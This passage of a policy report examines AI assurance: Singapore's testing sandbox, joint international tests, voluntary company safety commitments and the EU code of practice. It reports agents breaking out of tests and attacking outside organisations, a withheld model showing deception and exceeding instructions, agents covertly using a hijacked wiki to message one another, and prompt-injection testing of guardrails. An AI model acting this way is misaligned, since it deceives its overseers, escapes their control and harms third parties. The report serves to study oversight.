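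No one published a pass mark either. If the tool had got 95 of the 100 recommendations right, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 89% to 98%. At the low end, about one recommendation in nine would be wrong, and the hospital would have to decide whether that is acceptable without a doctor checking. The participants recognised that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones.

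Two other participants provide slightly better evidence of change. Standard Chartered's group chief data officer told Andrews, in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, that the bank's email writer was still in its trial stage in late 2025 while the bank incorporated what it had learned. The test may therefore have influenced a release, although the bank does not specify what it changed. The head of Tookitaki, which sells a tool for investigating money laundering, credits its tester with "enhancing product resilience" in Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*. This praise comes from a customer, appears on the tester's own website and includes no figures.

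Changi Airport had the best plan for demonstrating an improvement. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the airport and PRISM Eval divided their work into a first measurement, a round of improvements and a second measurement. The case study doesn't include the results of either measurement, so readers can't tell whether the improvements worked.

### The sandbox and its rules

On 7 July 2025 IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Siew's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (2025) reported that it would also cover AI agents, data leaks, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The sandbox does not relax any rules for participants, unlike those that India's governance committee proposed. The AI Verify Foundation's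 *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that participants can keep regulators out, nobody certifies the applications, and results stay with the deployer and the tester unless they choose to share them.

A new entrant also has to add to what the organisers already know, for example by bringing a new industry or type of risk. This makes sense for a research programme, but it makes retesting harder. If the hypothetical bank wanted to retest its Hindi answers after an update, it might not qualify.

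ST Engineering, a defence and technology group, used the sandbox to compare two guardrails for a tool that analyses possible misinformation. *AGILTrust* describes how the tester, AIDX, hid hostile instructions in realistic news transcripts and ran the same tests with each guardrail. The main measure was the share of cases that produced no undesirable output. A guardrail that blocked nearly everything could score well on that measure, so the testers also had to check for refusals and empty reports. The two companies spent 47 working days in total, including four for ST Engineering to review the results and assess whether the tool was ready for use. They did not publish the scores or the choice of guardrail.

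IMDA also turned lessons from the pilot into a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications, linked to Moonshot, the foundation's free testing software. The consultation version covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and hostile prompts. It did not cover unequal performance across languages, though under the sandbox's guidance participants should consider unfair treatment of customers.

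### Guidance on agents, and on testers

AI agents need different tests because they take actions as well as answer questions. In January 2026, IMDA published a governance framework for agents. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can use and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, began a separate AI Agents Sandbox in August 2025. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) gives the results of its trials in software testing, AI safety and social assistance. In one trial, testers gave an agent personal information that an application form did not require. In a significant number of cases the agent entered some of it anyway, and it only occasionally asked a person first, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant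 risks*. This finding is more informative than most of the assurance cases, and a company with a stake in the technology helped to produce it. Deployers can act on it by withholding data the agent doesn't need.

In May 2026 Teo announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* reports that the foundation wants to build a supply of competent testers for industries from healthcare to hiring. Participants in the pilot had asked for accreditation and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri have proposed a similar scheme for Britain, so Singapore could provide the first evidence on whether the approach works.

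### When several countries run the same test

Singapore has also faced the problem of inconsistent results in international testing. Its institute helped lead three rounds of joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

- *November 2024.* The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run before the network's first meeting, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records. They wanted to find out how to test across borders at all. The subject was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the tests covered academic knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, and performance in several languages.
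- *Early 2025.* Singapore and Japan announced a joint testing report in February, the same day as the assurance pilot, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). The aim was to see whether safeguards hold up outside English. Institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. How well the safeguards worked varied with the language and the type of harm, and AI judges sometimes disagreed with human markers.
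- *July 2025.* The third round dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber security. The institutes were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models.

Institutes can get different results from the same test for mundane reasons. One may use a compressed copy of the model, or a setting that makes its answers more random. Translators may turn a blunt request into a polite one, and graders may disagree about whether a partial refusal counts as safe. With agents, the number of attempts matters a lot. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time, an institute that allows one attempt will record 30%, while one that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will record 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who compared them would think one country had found a much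 more dangerous agent.

Whoever publishes a test score should include the settings and marking rules. The invented bank should do the same when it changes testers, or it may mistake the effect of a new marking rule for an improvement in its Hindi.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name better describes the group, which compares and improves test methods. The group has no power to approve a model or make a company fix one.

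### What voluntary testing can and cannot do

The pilot's results strongly support testing whole applications. Resaro found that the same model could pass or fail a test for invented facts depending on the instructions and subject matter around it. Advai reached a similar conclusion about CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages. The AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports that standard benchmarks were a poor guide to how well CheckMate resisted attack, and that the design of the service mattered as well as the choice of model. A national laboratory that tested only the model would have missed this, and could not have known when the airport's chatbot wrongly refuses a question that its own database could answer.

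But the participants are volunteers, so, as with NIST's framework, they are probably more careful than most companies. They also choose which application and risks to test, and help write the public account. The testers have commercial interests too, because the foundation lets them use a free test to win paid work, and a firm that hopes for a contract may soften its public criticism. Unique, a Swiss company that sells AI to banks, describes its test under a heading about how it successfully manages risks, but admits just below that the small sample limits what the results can show.

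The organisers have a reasonable answer to part of this. They wanted to learn how people assess risks and design tests, not to certify products, so they deliberately sought no access to the results. An IMDA official told Andrews that the sandbox exists to make testing easier, inform future standards and support a market for testing. Teo hopes that voluntary "soft" standards will form the basis for formal ones. On why companies would take part, Tan argued in *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2* that trust is a business risk, because hesitant customers make a company less competitive. Confidentiality probably also helps to recruit companies, as it may for CAISI's tests.

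That answer justifies keeping individual scores private, but it does not justify how little is known about what happened after the tests. Even the organisers cannot say how many of the 30 applications changed. They already require each participant to publish an account under seven headings, from the industry to the hours spent. They could add an eighth covering what the deployer changed after the test and whether anyone tested the application again.

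## Voluntary commitments: what companies promised and what they did

Singapore's volunteers each submitted one application for testing and mostly kept the results private. The largest AI developers have made much broader public promises to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026. These commitments are voluntary, meaning that when the companies signed, no law required them to keep their promises.

Companies' promises have become more specific over time. There is now good evidence that companies sometimes act on their own safety standards, but much less evidence that they do so because they promised a government they would.

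### Three sets of promises

The Biden administration collected the first set. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies (including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir) signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- test models by red-teaming, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
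- protect unreleased model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model) from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated images and sound
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign it without ever building a model it covered. In September the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

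The second set of commitments came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models and setting its own thresholds for them. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the framework had to define thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them.

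By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had promised the British institute early access had reportedly not given it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

President Trump published the third set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, although the White House's December statement names SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, are not on the list. The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

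- *By 31 December 2026*, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- *By 31 January 2027*, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These commitments are much easier to check than a promise to research risks to society, because anyone will be able to ask on New Year's Day whether Meta has an auditor. However, the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and a "minimum internal standard" could be very low if the company sets it. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

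| Promises | Signatories | Who checks | If a company breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 | Nobody | No penalty |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at first, later more | Mainly the company itself | No penalty in the commitments |
| White House, 2026 | 6 | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee | "Morally binding", but no legal penalty |

### What companies could show for 2023

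The 2023 promises have had the most thorough check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator on which they found enough evidence.

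Two researchers made all 480 yes-or-no judgments separately and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. If both researchers had guessed, answering yes about as often as in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. They disagreed partly because the commitments were vague. For example, companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy" without defining what would count.

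The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 out of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3% (four points), but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure fits its other results. The highest score was two of the three indicators, which three companies met, so the other two companies that scored above zero must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

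Some of the better results overstate what companies did. A company that makes no AI images or sound automatically got all four points for labelling them. If such a company scored 11 out of 30 (37%), it earned only 7 of the 26 points that applied to it (27%). All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined NIST's consortium. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies shared information about risks there, so they gave no point for sharing it.

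### What a score for disclosure leaves out

A zero in this study means that a company published too little evidence, not necessarily that it did nothing. A company might guard its model weights very well but not explain how, because the details could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI published some information about their security, so the other companies could probably have done the same without helping thieves.

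The opposite mistake, giving a company the point for describing a safeguard that works badly or isn't running, is more worrying. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

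A clearer example came in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and discovering it changed its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anyone scoring Anthropic's published policies six months into the gap would probably have given it full marks for the filter, because the problem could be found only by checking the filter itself. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the problem, and the incident supports the case for regular risk reports.

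The study also cannot show that the promises changed how companies behaved. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Scores from before July 2023 would have helped to test this explanation.

The Seoul commitments did not assign anyone to count or grade the companies' frameworks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, when more than 16 companies had signed. A newer count is hard to find, and so is a grading from 2026. A count also wouldn't show whether a framework's thresholds are strict or set so high that no model will ever reach them. It is more useful to look at what companies did when their own standards conflicted with their plans.

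### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had found high levels of deception and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. Deception and exceeding instructions matter most in that kind of work because nobody is watching each step.

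OpenAI gave up a product launch after a bad test result, even though its competitors release new models every few weeks. This is evidence that internal safety standards are not only for show, and such evidence is usually missing.

But this is one decision, and outsiders know little about the standard the model had to meet. Jain's explanation, as reported, includes no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the model that did worse than its predecessors in the British institute's simulated attacks, so the standard was evidently low enough for that model to pass. In November, OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If it did much better on the same tests, the delay led to a safer product, but outsiders would need both sets of results to know.

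It is also unclear whether any promise to a government influenced the decision. OpenAI shelved the model one day before it signed the accord and two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it had strong reasons to be careful anyway. The faults Jain described do not clearly qualify as "intolerable" risks under the Seoul commitments.

A company that decides not to release a model may still let its staff use it. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as in customers' hands. That is the right aim, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 promises give the public a way to check whether OpenAI meets it.

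### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's case is about whether a company will admit that it has crossed its own line. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The worry is that models could improve faster than anyone can test them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two parts:

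1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. It is plausible that the cause is AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version it gave METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

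The result was "cannot tell", as in the invented bank's first test, so "not yet" makes it sound more certain than it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's expectations also count under the policy, so it would be hard to describe a figure of 1.97 and rising as safely below the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. If they had, the August report understated the acceleration.

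A second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered the following months. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is an index of many benchmarks, which had been rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively judged that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

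Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card (a safety document) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's assessment covered only that model.

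METR's review may have influenced Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and its models had improved since August. There is better evidence that outside reviews change Anthropic's documents. METR reviewed the previous risk report, from February, and complained that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates the research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response (METR, 2026). By autumn, METR thought it was seeing substantial acceleration without full automation.

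From August to October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up. That concern may well be justified, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended on the missing material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a more limited review of another section of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication altogether but redacted nothing.

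There is no public sign that crossing the threshold delayed a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes an earlier version of the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A company that pauses alone loses customers and may not make anyone safer if its rivals continue. That is a serious argument, but it also implies that a company acting alone will not voluntarily promise some of the most important safety measures.

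### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a way for companies to try out different methods, so that legislators can later require the ones that work. The 2023 commitments were explicitly meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues.

Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary commitment becoming law. A few companies wrote them voluntarily, and the Seoul signatories then promised to do the same. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The European Union's code of practice also asks for such frameworks. A company that has already published a framework can't easily argue that the requirement is impossible to meet. Outside audits could become compulsory in the same way if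 the six companies hire good auditors.

Critics answer that promises take the pressure off governments. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action while it changes nothing. The promises of 2023 included red-teaming by outsiders, and more than three years later the federal government is still asking companies to accept outside checks voluntarily. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation after the accord. The administration has also proposed to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. If Congress agreed, that could undo California's law, the clearest case of a promise that became binding.

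The administration might still turn the accord into binding regulation, an option that Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports the White House was considering. Nobody can say how quickly Congress would have acted without the companies' promises, and it has often failed to pass technology laws when there were no such promises. It is therefore plausible but unproven that promises delay law, and there is at least one clear case, at the state level, of promises preparing the way for it.

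The "first draft" argument also depends on what outsiders can learn from the voluntary period, because legislators can't copy a method they haven't seen. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework under which companies voluntarily give the government early access to models, and objected to running such a process in secret. Outsiders also can't see the scores behind OpenAI's decision or the evidence that Anthropic redacted, although Anthropic has a better reason for withholding it.

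Anthropic's filing is a small hint of what legal liability can add. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, although it based this partly on models it had yet to build. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company's lawyers will scrutinize a phrase like "not yet" much more closely there. But three months of progress and METR's review also came between the two statements, so liability may have had nothing to do with the change.

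The accord's auditors could provide much better evidence than the 2023 promises did, if the companies let them. A useful contract would give the auditor access to the safeguards as well as the policies, since the gap in Anthropic's filter would not have appeared in any policy document. It would let the auditor publish its main conclusions and disclose any redactions, as METR did. It would also set a date for the first report, because a company could meet the accord's deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and then wait years for a finding.

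## The European Union: a code of practice backed by law

The European Union also asks AI developers to sign a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Developers that refuse must still obey the law behind it, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Both cover "general-purpose" models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks.

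Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information from these developers, order access to their models and fine them. By early December it had asked them many questions but had not issued any fines. Developers now publish documents they did not publish before, but none is publicly known to have changed a model because of the code.

### Thirteen chairs and nearly a thousand participants

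The AI Office ran the drafting, and thirteen outside experts, many of them academics, chaired the four working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The other groups dealt with transparency and copyright, risk assessment, and how companies govern themselves. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies, academics, civil society groups and EU governments all commented on the drafts, which changed a good deal:

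- *First draft, November 2024.* The chairs set out an outline with many open questions.
- *Second draft.* They added detail, including performance indicators for checking whether a company had kept each promise. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they admitted that they had worked on individual items more than on making the parts fit together. Comments were due by 15 January 2025.
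- *Third draft, March 2025.* The indicators disappeared. The chairs also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess to a list of risks they might consider.
- *Final text, 10 July 2025.* The chairs cut the safety commitments from 16 to 10, mostly by merging them. They also added a duty for open-source developers, who must now warn users not to infringe copyright. The third draft had exempted them, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out.

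The final text came about two months late, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. That left developers just over three weeks to read it before their legal duties began on 2 August 2025.

### Signing, half-signing and refusing

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, help developers meet Article 53 of the AI Act, which applies to all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. It requires developers to document their models for regulators and for the businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data.

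The safety and security chapter covers Article 55, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

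A company that signs the code can use it to show how it meets these duties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by other routes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing doesn't prove compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", which under the Act comes from following formal European standards, not the code.

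A company that rejects the code must show by other means that it complies with the law. Commission guidance suggests that it compare its own measures with the code and explain the differences, so it may still end up using the code as a reference.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. Some small companies have since left the list and others have joined. It now divides the main developers as follows:

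- *Signed in full.* Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among 21 companies.
- *Signed in part.* xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation.
- *Declined.* Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list either. The AI Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

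### One duty, from the law to a test result

Suppose a developer's next model might be good at breaking into computer networks. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce this risk, but contains no test and no limit. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) supplies a procedure:

1. *Identify the risk.* Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. For cyber attacks, it writes down how an attacker might use the model and whom that would hurt.
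2. *Set a level.* The developer defines tiers of risk, usually by what the model can do, and decides which are unacceptable. It has to leave a safety margin.
3. *Test.* Its staff measure how well the model attacks practice networks. In most cases outside evaluators must test it too.
4. *Apply safeguards.* The developer might filter requests, watch for misuse or limit who gets access. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must hold the model back or withdraw it.
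5. *Report.* It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, and later reports any serious incidents.

The safety margin in step two matters because test results only estimate a model's true success rate. Suppose the developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it can break into a well-defended network in more than 10% of attempts. Testers run 50 attempts, and 3 succeed. The observed rate is 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 16%, so the true rate could easily be over the limit. For the whole interval to fall below 10%, all 50 attempts would have to fail. A developer that takes the margin seriously would therefore run many more attempts, or treat 3 successes as a reason to add safeguards.

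The developer sets the limit itself, as under the American framework from NIST, but here the AI Office can read the developer's reasoning and challenge it. The developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model, so a challenge may come after millions of people have started using it.

Much of the procedure already existed inside the big companies. OpenAI first published its framework in 2023. The April 2025 version puts a model in the "High" category if it could, for example, automate a whole cyber attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and requires safeguards before release. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company described in July 2026 how its practices fit the code. Companies also adopted such frameworks under the Seoul commitments. For a company like OpenAI, the code mainly adds the last step and the possibility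 that a regulator will disagree.

The code also addresses a problem that Sadek and colleagues found in many companies, where nobody has the job of pushing for the principles. Signatories must say who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. They must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Even so, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, found that this division of responsibilities particularly needed clarifying and offered a checklist.

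The hypothetical bank would not sign the code, because the code covers models, not the products businesses build from them. The bank would benefit from the developer's documentation, and the AI Office has opened a channel for businesses like it to complain if a developer breaks the rules. But unequal error rates in Hindi and English are unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

### Too close to industry, or too hard on it

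Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large developers had too much influence on the code. They said the developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to make their case. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that these workshops were one of the ways to give feedback.

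The changes between the drafts are consistent with the complaint. Dropping the performance indicators made the code harder for outsiders to check, and many civil society groups had wanted discrimination to stay on the compulsory list. But they don't show who persuaded the chairs. Governments and small companies might also have wanted a shorter text, and the chairs may have decided on their own that it was better.

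The Commission says that independent experts wrote the code and that many kinds of organisations took part. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, the chairs of the safety chapter also call themselves independent experts, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Meeting the developers separately also made practical sense, because they know how long it takes to test a model and which safeguards stop the product from working. The Commission could still have published detailed minutes, which would have let everyone else compare what the companies asked for with what they got.

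Companies and the US government made the opposite complaint. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral still signed the code. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

Officially, the code helps developers meet duties they already have "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted by Paul, Weiss. That is legally correct, but a company that refuses to sign has to design another way to comply and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough, so signing is somewhat less voluntary in practice than in law. Meta also has a point about uncertainty, because signatories accept that they will often need to use at least the "state of the art", and the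 meaning of that term is open to dispute in a field that changes every few months.

There is better evidence on how much extra work the code requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the claim that the code is a heavy burden, at least for large developers. It also gives some support to the view that the code requires too little, since a code that mostly describes what leading companies already promise will not change them much. However, the study compared documents, and a company may find it expensive to do consistently what it previously only said it did.

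A new developer without a safety framework has more to do, but METR (2025) published a free template, based mainly on the code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could use the template to produce a presentable framework quickly, and the AI Office would then have to determine whether the company followed it.

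### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

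British MPs have asked for some powers similar to the AI Office's, but the Office has fewer people to use its powers than the British institute has. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. A regulation in force since 10 August, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets the Office bring in outside experts to evaluate models. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the Office.

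The EU has delayed other parts of the AI Act, but not these. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, it would have more time to comply with the rules for that system, but its assistant must already tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

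The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

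These first requests were the mildest kind. A company that ignores one risks a fine for not answering only if the Commission sends another.

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced the most questions, because their agents broke out of tests during the summer and attacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

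That is fast for EU enforcement but slow compared with the pace of AI development. OpenAI has released at least two new models since its agents attacked Hugging Face. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### The wiki and the research exemption

One incident shows how hard it is to write a reporting duty for AI. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and, over two months, wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it had received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

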